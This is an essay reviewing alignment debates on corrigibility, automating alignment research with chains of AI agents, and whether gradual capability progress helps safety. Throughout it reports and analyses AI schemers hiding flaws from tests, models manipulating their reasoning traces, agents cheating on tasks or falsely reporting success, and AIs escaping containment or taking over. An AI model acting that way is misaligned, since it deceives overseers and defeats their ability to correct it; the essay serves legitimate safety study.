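Developers could expose the AI to each new condition slowly, while researchers keep trying to provoke bad behaviour and train it away. Gillen doesn't expect this to help much once the AI is a better researcher than people are. If such an AI discovers that it would rather not be corrigible, it can probably also tell when people are testing it. Going slowly also doesn't show developers whether they have removed a flaw or hidden it.

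Many of the flaws would not show up in advance if developers read the AI's chain of thought, because the AI itself would not yet have thought about the ambition or examined the habit. Gillen adds that current models already plan ahead before they write each word, since they could not otherwise produce a paragraph that flows. A future AI could use the same ability to consider what a thought would reveal before writing it down. This fits Pachocki's report that newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning. Gillen expects developers to see an ambiguous but worrying sign, retrain the AI until the sign disappears, and then give the AI more freedom.

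He accepts that finding and fixing each problem improves the odds a little, but still considers this approach almost certain to fail. He reached that estimate by imagining possible AI designs in detail and asking how many flaws could survive every available test. He admits that someone looking for flaws this way may come up with many implausible ones. The exercise gives developers good reason to look for hidden flaws, but is much weaker evidence of how many exist.

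Gillen sees one way for the approach to turn out well. The engineers, or the AI agents working with them, might realise how bad they are at spotting and fixing such problems. They could then push for a pause while researchers develop AI systems whose beliefs and desires people can read directly.

### Replies to Gillen

Harms has accepted much of this. In the Doom Debates discussion, he described how engineers might respond to a flaw by adding training examples that only make the flaw harder to see, and then release a system that kills everyone. He now expects engineers to run out of visible flaws to fix long before an AI is reliably corrigible, unless researchers develop a much better theory of how AI minds work. He still considers corrigibility the best available target. Gillen would also choose it over human values as a target, because it leaves room to correct later mistakes.

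Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who had argued for something like the basin, now agrees that there "really isn't much of a basin". He still expects useful help from AI of roughly human ability that has not yet discovered it is misaligned, and thinks fairly small changes to alignment techniques might be enough. He also suggested that optimists may be unmoved by the ship example because, if the ocean is much like the lake, the builder can make the ship twice as strong as the lake requires and stop worrying. Herd himself thinks training today is very different from what a powerful AI will face in use.

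Another commenter asked why an AI could not notice and report a problem just as it began to take hold. Gillen answered that many such changes happen too fast, since people who realise they don't endorse a habit usually realise it all at once. Others pointed out that people often take a long time to drop such a habit, and that they tend to lose their religion in stages. Gillen thought the religious comparison was decent. In that comparison, developers would be like a pastor who talks a doubter round at each stage, which sometimes works. Whether there is a basin may therefore depend partly on how long an AI stays willing to report a change that has begun.

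One reader argued that shipbuilders can test whether a ship would survive a storm ten years away. They can leave bolts in warm seawater, which causes ten years' worth of rust in about a month, and then measure the bolts' strength. Developers might similarly put a copy of an AI through years of simulated research in a sealed environment. This would work best for dangers that somebody had already thought of, as with rust. An AI that recognised the simulation might also behave well only there.

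The same reader thought that an AI uncertain about what people want would always have reason to learn from them. Gillen replied that it would stop deferring once it had learned enough, even if a design mistake had led it to the wrong conclusions. The reader accepted that deference would fade, but thought that by then the AI would understand people's values at least as well as people could explain them, and that strong new evidence would make it reconsider. *Corrigibility scales to value alignment* (2026) similarly argues that any AI able to do science must recognise unfamiliar situations, and should become more cautious and corrigible in them. But an AI can recognise that a situation is new without concluding that people's judgement is better than its own.

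Carlsmith sets a lower standard in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*. An AI need not share people's long-term aims or have human-like motives, as long as it rejects the opportunities to go rogue that it actually gets. By this standard, a hidden flaw matters only if a real situation brings it out. Gillen worries that a long research career will include such situations.

A commenter on *Why corrigibility is hard and important* accuses pessimists of counting every AI that is hard to steer as confirmation of their view, but not changing their minds when the cause proves easy to fix. A version of this complaint could be made about Gillen's argument. Both that argument and the optimists' view imply that developers will find today's visible flaws easy to fix, so success in fixing them can't settle the dispute.

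### How many ways a system can drift

One sceptic argued that a broad basin is unlikely because an AI can change in a vast number of ways. If there are a million independent ways to drift, and each has a 99.999% chance of correcting itself, the chance that all of them do is only about one in 22,000.

A critic replied that the same reasoning would prove that valleys don't exist, because the lowest point of a valley has to be lower than its surroundings in infinitely many directions. Valleys are common because the slopes in different directions have the same geological causes. The critic also expected training and self-modification to push an AI in relatively few of the possible directions. Christiano had made a similar point in *Corrigibility*. He was certain that some small changes would ruin a corrigible AI, and saw the task as designing AI systems whose likely successors avoid those changes.

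The sceptic was not convinced that there are few directions, because every new insight changes an AI a little. Reading about a comatose patient might lead someone to think about consciousness and unexpectedly become slightly less opposed to murder. Developers also need the bottom of the valley to be at a place they chose in advance, but most places are not the bottom of a valley.

Many flaws seem easy to correct. If an AI follows only polite instructions, people can politely ask it to turn itself into one that follows all instructions. The sceptic agreed that this works for most flaws but doubted that it works for every one, and a single exception could be enough to keep the system from becoming aligned. If a thousand kinds of flaw each start at 0.01, and 999 of them halve in every generation while one grows by 10%, then after 50 generations the 999 have practically vanished and the last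 has reached 1.17. So even if nearly all directions are stable, the most important question is whether anything ever pushes the system in an unstable one.

Harms has since added that two systems can be close in behaviour but far apart in design. An AI might be almost perfectly corrigible, yet developers might need an entirely new architecture to remove its last flaws. A change that large could easily take the next system out of the basin.

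### Whether human values have a basin

Wei Dai asked in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) whether the overseer is a safe point for the AI to converge on. People may be wrong about their own values. They may give too much weight to the ideology of their time, refuse to hear arguments against their moral beliefs, or prefer advisers who agree with them. They may also be careless with new dangers, such as messages an AI has optimised to persuade them. A corrigible AI would help such people get what they currently want. Concluding that the result is good requires assuming that the people and the AI together would move towards the values people ought to have.

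Dai noted that this assumption would also weaken the case for corrigibility. If human values have their own broad basin of attraction, an AI that learned them imperfectly might also correct its errors, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage.

One reply to Dai defended Christiano by pointing out that each successor in a corrigible chain looks to the same human overseers instead of copying its predecessor's idea of what they want, so one system's misunderstanding need not carry over to the next. This is an advantage as long as the overseers stay roughly the same, but AI may change them. Another commenter described a slippery slope in which AI shapes the society that people grow up in, and those people then decide what to correct in the AI. Each step could seem reasonable to the people of the time and still lead to a future that people today would rightly reject, such as one where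 everyone lives with an electrode stimulating their brain's pleasure centre.

Abram Demski guessed that human values have a broad basin if people are careful enough, though it may be thin in some directions. An AI could look for mistakes in its own reasoning, using its best current idea of what counts as a mistake, and might remove errors faster than it introduced them. Dai doubted that people would be careful enough. He generously estimated that about three people were working full time on how such reasoning and people's preferences about their own preferences bear on AI risk.

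Another reader thought that mistaken values cause lasting disaster only if they become permanent, and that corrigibility guards against this by keeping the AI open to change. Dai replied that overseers who don't want to reconsider their values could make them permanent anyway. If an AI had learned those values directly, people might at least be able to inspect what it had learned and see the problem.

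### Measuring self-correction

Evidence for a basin of attraction would have to show that deviation from a fixed standard shrinks over several generations. As with the limit on Gandhi's pills, outsiders should set that standard before the chain begins.

Planting known flaws, as suggested earlier for estimating *L*, could also test Gillen's argument. Developers could give the first system some flaws that ordinary tests reveal and others that appear only under conditions the repair team can't reproduce, such as months of independent work. Each system would then help the team build the next, and outsiders would measure both kinds of flaw. If Gillen is right, only the first kind will shrink. If both shrank, that would be substantial evidence for Christiano's view.

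A second chain, in which the team worked without the AI's help, would show how much of the improvement came from ordinary debugging. Planting larger flaws in some chains would roughly indicate how wide the basin is. The most important flaw to plant would be a slight unwillingness to accept correction, because Christiano's argument depends on the AI remaining willing to accept it. Even good results would leave some doubt, since flaws that researchers know how to plant may be easier to find than those that arise in training.

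## The case for and against handing alignment research to AI

In a handoff, developers would rely on each generation of AI to find the flaws in the next. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe and criticise this plan in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. People first confirm that an initial system, Agent 0, is not scheming. Many copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers to align Agent 1 and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys Agent 1, which joins the team that assesses Agent 2. These steps repeat with each new system, up to systems far more capable than any person.

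With each link, people do less of the work. At first, agents write code, run experiments and look for bad behaviour, while people choose the research directions and decide what the results mean. Later, agents invent the research methods and put together the safety assessments, and people act more like a funding body that reviews what its grant holders send in. Clymer points out that a company could complete the handoff without deciding to. If agents finish 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, they do about twenty years of one person's work every day, so a researcher who still approves each release can't have read all the work behind it.

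### Why developers want to do this

Pachocki wants OpenAI's planned automated researcher to help build safety cases for increasingly capable AI. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in September that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. More than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning. But several teams had stopped holding sessions to help researchers with problems, because agents now did much of that work.

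Pachocki gives a further reason why OpenAI can rely less and less on reading chains of thought. The company tries not to reward or penalise what a model writes there, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide bad intentions. This is becoming harder because models now reason while they talk to people, use tools and work with other AI systems, and the company has to supervise many of those exchanges. A check that works on one agent in the chain may therefore work less well on the next. Pachocki hopes monitors with access to the network's internal activity will help. He thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

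The main argument for automating alignment research anyway is lack of time. Carlsmith fears that AI will greatly speed up AI development while safety work still depends on people, who are slow and few. He compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. People could work out how to build one on their own, or they could first build an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as top human experts. He argues that people who could align a superintelligence could also align this weaker system, so the second route is feasible whenever the first is, and may be feasible even when the first is not.

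Carlsmith distinguishes this from a handoff, which comes only when people no longer make a meaningful difference to the research's safety or quality. Before then, people could still review the AI's research as it appeared and step in when they found a problem. He also expects AI to become capable of alignment research in time, because an AI capable of taking over would probably be capable of this research too, and would eventually need it to align its own successors. The difficulty is getting AI to use that ability safely on people's behalf.

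### From three months' work to decades

Clymer defended a full handoff in February 2025. He compared AI agents with the people they would replace, who also make mistakes, leak secrets and miss warnings. He argued that a developer should hand over the work once the agents are at least as capable as those people in every relevant skill, and at least as trustworthy. He expected trustworthiness to be much harder to establish than capability.

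Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to produce good ones. He imagined that in 2020 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wanted an AI to tell it honestly whether its view that advanced AI would arrive around 2050 was groundless. The AI could be trained only on Open Philanthropy's own material. Whenever Open Philanthropy's judges held a contest for the best criticism of their views, they gave the prize to someone who said the danger was even smaller than they thought, so an AI that learned from those judges would learn to reassure them.

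In reply, Clymer proposed a chain of simulated experts. Developers would train an AI to imitate a top researcher, such as Yudkowsky, doing three months of work. The simulated Yudkowskys would build a version that can do six months of work, that version would build one that can do twelve, and so on. The chain can be short, because eight doublings turn three months into 64 years.

At each step, the overseers judge a system that works for only twice as long as they do. Clymer thought that ten copies of a system that works for three months could together tell whether a six-month version was as good as it should be. He also argued that behaviour rarely changes much when the situation changes only a little, unless the system has been behaving well just to pass its tests. The overseers' main job at each step would be to rule out this pretence.

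Clymer expected the objection that small errors would build up, and answered that the simulated experts would watch for them. Copies that differed enough to go wrong in different ways could notice and correct each other's errors. Identical copies would be much worse at this, because a persuasive piece of philosophy might change all their values at once, whereas a human overseer might have seen it spreading and stopped it. He therefore required that agents be no more likely to go wrong together than an agent and a person would be.

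Like Christiano, he hoped that small deviations would shrink, but he admitted he didn't know whether they would. He said the agents could investigate that as well as human researchers could. This is a fair answer only if the first agents are already as trustworthy as the people they replace.

Yudkowsky did not believe that developers could train an AI to simulate him without it becoming dangerous, because a mind at that level starts to reflect on itself. He compared the plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Clymer accepted the comparison after changing "controlling" to "creating". He thought the people at the start could justifiably trust the systems at the end, even though they could not force those systems to behave well. He agreed that the first simulations might turn dangerous by default, and described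 preventing this as most of what human researchers need to do. Both men thought the plan depends heavily on its base case, but they disagreed about how hard it is to make those first simulations safe.

### What to do after catching a schemer

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, expected the first three-month simulation to scheme and asked what developers would do when they noticed. If they trained the model until the signs disappeared, they would probably make it a better schemer. Like Gillen, he thought developers couldn't tell whether they had fixed a flaw or only hidden it, so ordinary trial and error wouldn't help. Clymer suggested training against one detection method and checking the result with a different one. He agreed that the work would be tricky and require some paranoia.

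Another reader proposed using detectors only to reject models. When a model failed, developers would discard it and train a new one with a different method. Suppose half of all training methods produce schemers, and a detector catches 90% of schemers without flagging any honest models. About 9% of the models that pass will be schemers. This figure does not rise with the number of rejected models, as long as the developers pick each new method at random. In practice they would learn from their failures, and might gradually find methods that produce schemers the detector misses.

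The filter's value also depends on how common honest models are before filtering. If 99% of training methods produce schemers, 91% of the models that pass the same detector will be schemers. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the first link would therefore expect the filter to help little.

### Dividing long projects into short ones

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that several three-month copies can't in general do what one six-month copy does. Some calculations must be done one step at a time, and no realistic number of extra workers will speed them up much. The copies could take turns, but each could pass on what it had learned only through a narrow channel, such as a set of notes. He said the research organisation Ought had tried roughly this years before, without success. Developers could cut the work into pieces so small that notes were enough, but then the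 combined result might be unsafe even if each piece was safe, as Yudkowsky had argued against Christiano.

Clymer gave up his example of teams of short-term copies, which he had used mainly because they were simple to describe, but he kept the idea of a chain of AI generations. He actually expected developers to train the first agents mostly on tasks with checkable answers, then finish with some training on tasks that are harder to check. Each generation would train the next in much the same way until one found a better method.

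Wentworth then asked why good performance on checkable tasks should carry over to judging whether a successor is safe, which people can't check. Clymer replied that developers could study how an agent changes its mind in response to new evidence. If it did so as sensibly as the most reasonable people, he would expect its reasoning over a long period to turn out about as well as theirs. Developers can observe how an agent changes its mind over short periods, but they would still have to extrapolate to years of work.

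An honest agent may also lack a skill it needs. One reader imagined a kind, well-behaved musician who takes charge of a country's economy and ruins it. Her kindness was real, but the job needed abilities that her earlier life had not tested. Clymer answered that developers must separately show that the agents are as skilled as top human experts. For some of the most important skills, showing this may be as hard as ruling out scheming.

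### Never aligning anything much smarter

Clymer's later chain, in *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, also never requires a system to align one vastly smarter than itself. Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their book that an AI clever enough to solve alignment for superintelligence would already be too clever to trust, but Clymer thinks his twelve-month agents would be enough to start the process. In the comments, he said that a slightly weaker superintelligence would oversee superintelligences building Dyson spheres, structures that surround a star to collect its energy. Whether people could trust that overseer depends on the system that trained it, and so on back to a system whose work people can evaluate.

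He also considered whether an early agent could secretly train its successor to serve it and take power later. To do that, the agent would have to break its instructions during a research task much like the ones it trained on, where it should be most reliable. An AI in sole command of an army would face a situation unlike any in its training, so developers would have far less reason to trust it. This reasoning gives little reassurance about an agent that schemes, because such an agent would see the research task as its opportunity.

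A critic replied that training rewards whatever looks good to the graders. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to make it look as if it was holding a ball, because this was easier than grasping it and the human graders couldn't tell the difference. An agent might similarly learn to produce unsound but convincing arguments that its successor is safe. The critic added that Anthropic's Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, where software can catch some of the cheating, and that alignment research has no such check. If an agent like this started the chain, small steps would not help, because it could pass the same fault to its successor and report no problems.

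### Greenblatt's Basin of Good Deference

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt sets scheming aside and considers what else the first trusted systems would need. He uses "deferring" to mean handing AI systems the management of other dangers and strategic decisions as well as alignment research. He thinks this is probably the best strategy available to people with very little time, but he also considers it a huge risk and would much rather have more time.

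He hopes that AI systems can enter a "Basin of Good Deference", where they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. The idea extends Christiano's basin of corrigibility to include wisdom and competence, because an AI that welcomes correction could still cause a disaster through bad judgement. For example, it might build a much more capable successor before anyone knew how to align it.

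The first trusted systems would have to remain corrigible and avoid seizing power while improving alignment and any important skills that commercial development neglects, such as judgement on questions where feedback is poor. They would also need to guard against outside dangers, including rival AI projects and biological weapons, and gain more time where they could. They would decide when to make AI more capable. If a rival were close enough behind, the least dangerous choice might be to press ahead without being sure that the next system was aligned.

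Greenblatt suggests that a reasonable target is systems that do as well as a diverse group of fairly virtuous safety researchers. They would have to maintain that standard while perhaps hundreds of thousands of copies ran at fifty times human speed, with each copy doing more than twelve years of work in three months. He guesses that making agents safely match top experts for about a month is most of the problem, and that extending this to a decade is easier. The earlier table of drifting errors gives some reason to doubt that the extension is easier, since chains that behave almost identically over ten steps can be very far apart after fifty.

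Staying in the basin takes extra work, which Greenblatt calls a tax and measures against the effort spent on raising capabilities. Suppose a developer's AI systems need four months of capability work before they can protect the world from rival projects, and the nearest rival is one month behind. A tax of 25% adds one month, which uses up the whole lead. A tax of 100% adds four months, so the systems would have to gain three more, perhaps by arranging an agreement with foreign competitors. Greenblatt thinks the tax could be negligible or could exceed the capability work tenfold. He expects it to fall as AI labour becomes more plentiful, because he believes extra thinking helps safety work more than capability work.

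In his personal judgement, the AI systems have a better than 90% chance of successfully managing the risks, given a good start and a small or moderate lead, such as one month. He puts a question mark after the figure. If a good start were only 50% likely, the chance of succeeding by this route would be about 45%. He is fairly confident that something like the basin is real, but says that nobody really knows what a system needs to be in it, and reaching it might be very hard.

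Finding out whether a system is in the basin would also be difficult. Developers need to know how it will handle tasks they can't check, including some too dangerous to try even once. They could test it in a field that people understand better, for instance by removing recent string theory from its training data and seeing whether it makes sensible progress. They could also vary how well people supervise its training and measure how far good behaviour extends beyond what the supervisors could check.

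Checking an AI's research may be a bigger obstacle than the length of the project. A trial lasting a fifth of the planned period would leave developers to extrapolate only by a factor of five, but people might need years to check several years' worth of conceptual research. Greenblatt expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if developers have to do all of it in a few months.

He would therefore defer to AI systems that are only slightly more capable than the job requires. Such systems are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. If a smarter system turned out to be necessary, these AI systems could deliberate at length about whether to build it, and because they think quickly, this would take little calendar time.

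### Mistakes that nobody notices

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that a handoff could fail catastrophically even if no agent ever schemes. They worry more about a team that wrongly believes it has aligned the next agent than about one that can't find a way to align it, because the second team at least knows this and can stop.

The argument against handing alignment research to AI starts from the kinds of judgement the research requires. Some tasks, such as proving a theorem, have clear criteria. Others, such as telling whether a picture shows a bus, have none, but people do them well anyway. The dangerous tasks are those that have no clear criteria and that people are systematically bad at. Alignment research has many of these, because developers can't give a powerful AI the chance to do serious harm and watch what happens. They have to use substitutes,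 such as honesty tests, and judge how much the results reveal about the behaviour they care about.

Human scientists make bad judgements too. In the nineteenth century, most physicists believed, without good evidence, that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Later experiments and theories corrected the mistake. But a company that makes an overoptimistic safety assessment might discover its mistake only after it has deployed a misaligned AI.

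Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes to be harder to find in research done by AI than in research done by people. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones that reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might reveal to a model, through a file name, that it is being tested for scheming. There would also be far more research to review, and some of it might depend on ideas that people can't follow.

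As evidence, they point to how models behave when a task is too hard. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of its attempts. The testers could catch this because they knew the tasks were impossible, but people overseeing alignment research often won't know whether a task can be done.

In Anthropic's experiments with automated alignment researchers, people chose the score that agents tried to improve. Once agents choose the scores themselves, a subtle flaw in one score will affect every later study that tries to improve that score.

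### Good studies and a bad conclusion

An assessment can be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose a developer initially puts the probability of scheming at 50%, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the agent is honest as if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, together they reduce the probability to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence and the probability should stay at 50%. The overall probability of scheming is then about 5%, some fifty times higher, and even a hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly change it.

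Developers can easily see when two papers use the same technique, but other connections between papers are much harder to spot. A connection can also start to matter suddenly. For example, several papers might be valid only while a model can't influence its own training, and they would all fail together if the next agent learned to do so. An agent could select the few most important papers to leave people with less evidence to combine, but people would then have to trust its selection.

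Existing methods of oversight don't solve this problem. Debate and iterated amplification break a hard question into simpler ones, and they usually rely on the answers being easy to combine. In a safety assessment, the answers are probabilities that depend on one another in ways that people may not fully understand. Some of the simpler questions will also require judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a large one.

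### Why each assessment must cover the next one

If the next agent will also do alignment research, assessing whether it is scheming isn't enough. Suppose the team correctly concludes that Agent 5 is honest, but Agent 5's research is so unfamiliar that nobody can judge it. Agent 5's assessment of Agent 6 might then look excellent but be badly wrong. When the team assesses Agent 5, it therefore also has to estimate the probability that people and agents can judge Agent 5's research well enough to assess Agent 6 reliably.

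Bowkis and colleagues mention this requirement only in a footnote, but the plan's step condition depends on it. A reliable assessment of Agent 6 has to cover the assessment of Agent 7 in the same way, so a complete assessment would extend to the end of the chain. The team could instead aim to stop when it notices that it can no longer judge the research, but Bowkis and colleagues are worried about mistakes that a team does not notice.

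Clymer had included a similar requirement in his proposal for a second line of defence, in which agents watch one another in case some are misaligned. The agents would regularly test whether they could get around the safeguards. Each test would have to show that the safeguards were strong enough to make the agents run the next test honestly. If a test did not show this, the developer would pause the work. Clymer expected that agents would eventually be able to get around such safeguards, and hoped to have better-aligned successors by then.

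### Replies to the argument about hidden errors

One reply is Carlsmith's plan to start with research that experiments can settle, since people have a fairly good record of judging ordinary science. Agents could study oversight, the detection of scheming and how training generalises before taking on conceptual work. Bowkis and colleagues object that even a routine-looking experiment involves judgement, for example about which behaviours to look for. This weakens the proposal but doesn't defeat it, because other agents can repeat an experiment with different choices and see whether the result changes. However, agents that share training may all overlook the same alternative.

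People can also judge research partly by how it came about. Someone who can't check a string theory textbook may still trust it because of who wrote it. Researchers often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to get things right, but Carlsmith notes that this evidence may be harder to get for an AI. Progress in understanding what AI systems are trying to do would therefore make all their other research easier to trust.

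Companies also have commercial reasons to work on this, because hard-to-check mistakes make AI less useful in many fields. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this, but warns that a solution might come too late, after AI has sped up its own development. Greenblatt expects companies to fix problems that show up quickly and reduce productivity. That would leave the problems that appear only in long, hard-to-check projects, the kind a handoff depends on most.

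Alignment researchers disagree strongly about which research is good, which might suggest that nobody's judgement is fit to pass on to an AI. Greenblatt mostly rejects this objection. He names four well-known researchers who disagree greatly with one another, and thinks an AI with judgement comparable to any of theirs would probably be good enough. Poorer judgement might make the work five times slower, but the AI systems could pursue many approaches at once and settle some disputes by experiment. Human researchers would face the same disagreements if they did the work themselves.

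Clymer considers a handoff justified if AI does no worse than the people it replaces. Bowkis and colleagues think a handoff might fail this standard, because AI research could contain more undetected mistakes than equivalent human research. They give reasons to expect this but don't measure how large the difference is.

They may also understate how much developers could learn from early mistakes. If a developer wrongly approves an agent too weak to do great harm, the agent's misbehaviour will often be visible and people can recover from it. Over several generations, the developer could record how often its assessments had been too optimistic, and why. That record would be much less useful for assessing the first agent capable of causing a catastrophe, especially if every assessment shared an assumption that would be false only for such an agent.

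Researchers can already test some of the disagreement with experiments. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training cutoff, so that the researchers know the right answers. One team could instruct an agent to hide errors in a set of papers, and another team could try to find them with AI help. Researchers could also ask agents to forecast groups of related events, which would directly test whether the agents treat connected pieces of evidence as independent.

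## Whether gradual progress makes AI safer

Handing alignment research to AI works only if developers have time between one system and the next to find flaws and repair them. Slow-takeoff optimists expect gradual progress to give them that time. Their argument has four links:

- AI abilities grow gradually, so slightly weaker systems come before every very capable one.
- The weaker systems have the same problems as the stronger ones, in a milder form.
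- Developers have time to fix those problems before the stronger systems arrive.
- The fixes still work on the stronger systems.

Much of the public argument has been about whether progress will be gradual. Yudkowsky and Soares say their prediction of disaster does not depend on the answer, because they expect the fixes to fail either way.

### Why people expect gradual progress to help

Christiano made an influential case for a slow takeoff in 2018. He defined it as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The economy now takes more than twenty years to double, so even his slow takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards. He argued mainly that people usually build a worse version of a technology before a better one, so companies would already be using AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone had AI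 that is excellent at it. Superhuman AI would then arrive in a world that weaker AI had already transformed. He still gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance. In 2022 he said that losing a bet with Yudkowsky about AI's progress in mathematics might raise this to 50%, and he has since lost the bet.

*Continuity assumptions* contrasts two pictures of AI. In the discrete picture, systems are either too weak to kill anyone or help with alignment, or strong enough that they could help but will kill people by default if misaligned. In the continuous picture, there are systems in between, such as one that tries to deceive its developers but does it badly. Kulveit imagines developers who keep testing a model for deception during training. Because no single training step takes the model from hopeless at deception to unstoppable, they can see the danger growing and stop.

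OpenAI has moved from the discrete picture to the continuous one. It used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, to arrive in a single moment. It believed the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems as if they were dangerous, so in 2019 it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, releasing each system helps safety because developers learn from how people use and misuse it, and society has time to adapt.

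MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives one researcher's opinion, objects that continuous progress need not be slow. OpenAI expects the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s. The researcher takes this to mean centuries of change in a few years, and adds that being able to predict an upheaval doesn't make it safe. OpenAI wrote only that the transformation would start within a few years, so it may have a longer period in mind. But OpenAI does not explain in its statement why a continuous transformation would be slow enough to manage.

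### What METR's trend measures

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known evidence that progress is smooth. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, double about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

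Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of an earlier METR update, had already found growth at about that rate, up from threefold annual growth before 2024. It forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but there was no sign of this by November.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) worried mainly that METR treats the time a person needs for each task as exactly known. Allowing for uncertainty in these times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in them could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

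Real work may also be harder than METR's tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR's trend with internal data from OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, he estimated horizons from benchmark scores that were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that the gap is growing. One likely reason is that METR's tasks are self-contained. In a January note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) said that most projects that take people months require collaboration, and that none of its tasks involved a back-and-forth with a person. If Naam is right, developers have more time than METR's trend suggests.

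Whether a curve looks smooth depends partly on what it measures. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that to call one improvement bigger than another, researchers need a scale on which every unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as degrees Celsius are equal steps in temperature. No measure of AI ability has such a scale. Going from one hour to two and going from 100 hours to 200 each count as one doubling, but nobody knows whether they are equally large improvements. A researcher could turn any steadily rising curve into a straight line by stretching the vertical axis in the right places.

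Yudkowsky expects that if anyone survives the arrival of superhuman AI, somebody will afterwards draw a smooth curve through it and conclude that everything went according to trend. A curve helps developers prepare only if they can draw it beforehand and know which point on it is dangerous. Attempts to draw it beforehand have had mixed results. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra used METR's trend to forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR soon afterwards estimated about 12 hours for a new model, up from about five for the previous leader, and that she decided her forecast was much too low. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her forecast, but it comes from harder tasks.

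### Smooth progress can still be too fast

Even a perfect forecast of time horizons would cover only capability, not safety. A time horizon measures whether a model can finish a task, so an honest model and a scheming one with the same skills could have the same horizon.

A gradual cause can also have an abrupt effect, as when one more point on the hacking test let a model out of its sealed environment. One commenter on the dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's book expected AI takeover to have a similar threshold, where a small rise in ability would leave people unable to contain an AI.

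The trend also indicates how much time developers have. Suppose they need nine months to understand a flaw, fix it and check the fix. If horizons doubled every seven months, as METR earlier estimated, the newest systems would by then handle tasks about two and a half times as long as the flawed system could. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the tasks would be nearly six times as long. In a chain like Clymer's, where each system takes on projects twice as long as the last one's, developers who kept up with this faster trend would have 3.6 months for each step.

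There may soon be less time to respond to each advance in AI. Between August and October 2026, a METR team studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. The team found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Its estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

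A reader asked Kulveit whether there was any practical difference between a sudden jump from a preschool child's intelligence to superintelligence and a continuous rise over 24 hours. The reader thought that people would waste even a two-year rise, but that thirty years would be "a different game". Kulveit answered that developers control how long they train a model. With fast enough monitoring they could stop at about human level, and an earlier, smaller disaster might have led them to set up such monitoring. Another reader pointed out that a misaligned AI could pretend to have stopped improving at about that level. So continuity gives developers a chance to slow down or stop, but they need to know when to do so and be willing to.

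### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares built their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), around the point when an AI first becomes powerful enough to kill everyone and to stop people from changing it. Developers can learn from failures only before that point, since a serious failure after it leaves nobody to learn. Yudkowsky says that approaching the point gradually doesn't help with this, because developers still have to perfect their methods before it and rely on them after it, when the methods have to work the first time.

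The book's online supplement gives the example of someone who wants to make a colleague, Bob, the dictator of a country. To see whether Bob would abuse his power, they first make him the pretend dictator of a town. But the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour there is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. To get better evidence about an AI, developers could try to convince it that it had a real chance to take over, or try to read its thoughts. Either method would rely on an untested theory of how the AI's mind works and how it would change as the AI became more capable.

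Rob Bensinger, of MIRI, uses a similar comparison to explain why slow growth doesn't solve the problem. A ruler who gives a general only one new soldier a day will eventually have a general who can stage a coup. Everything the ruler has learned about the general by then comes from a time when a coup would have failed.

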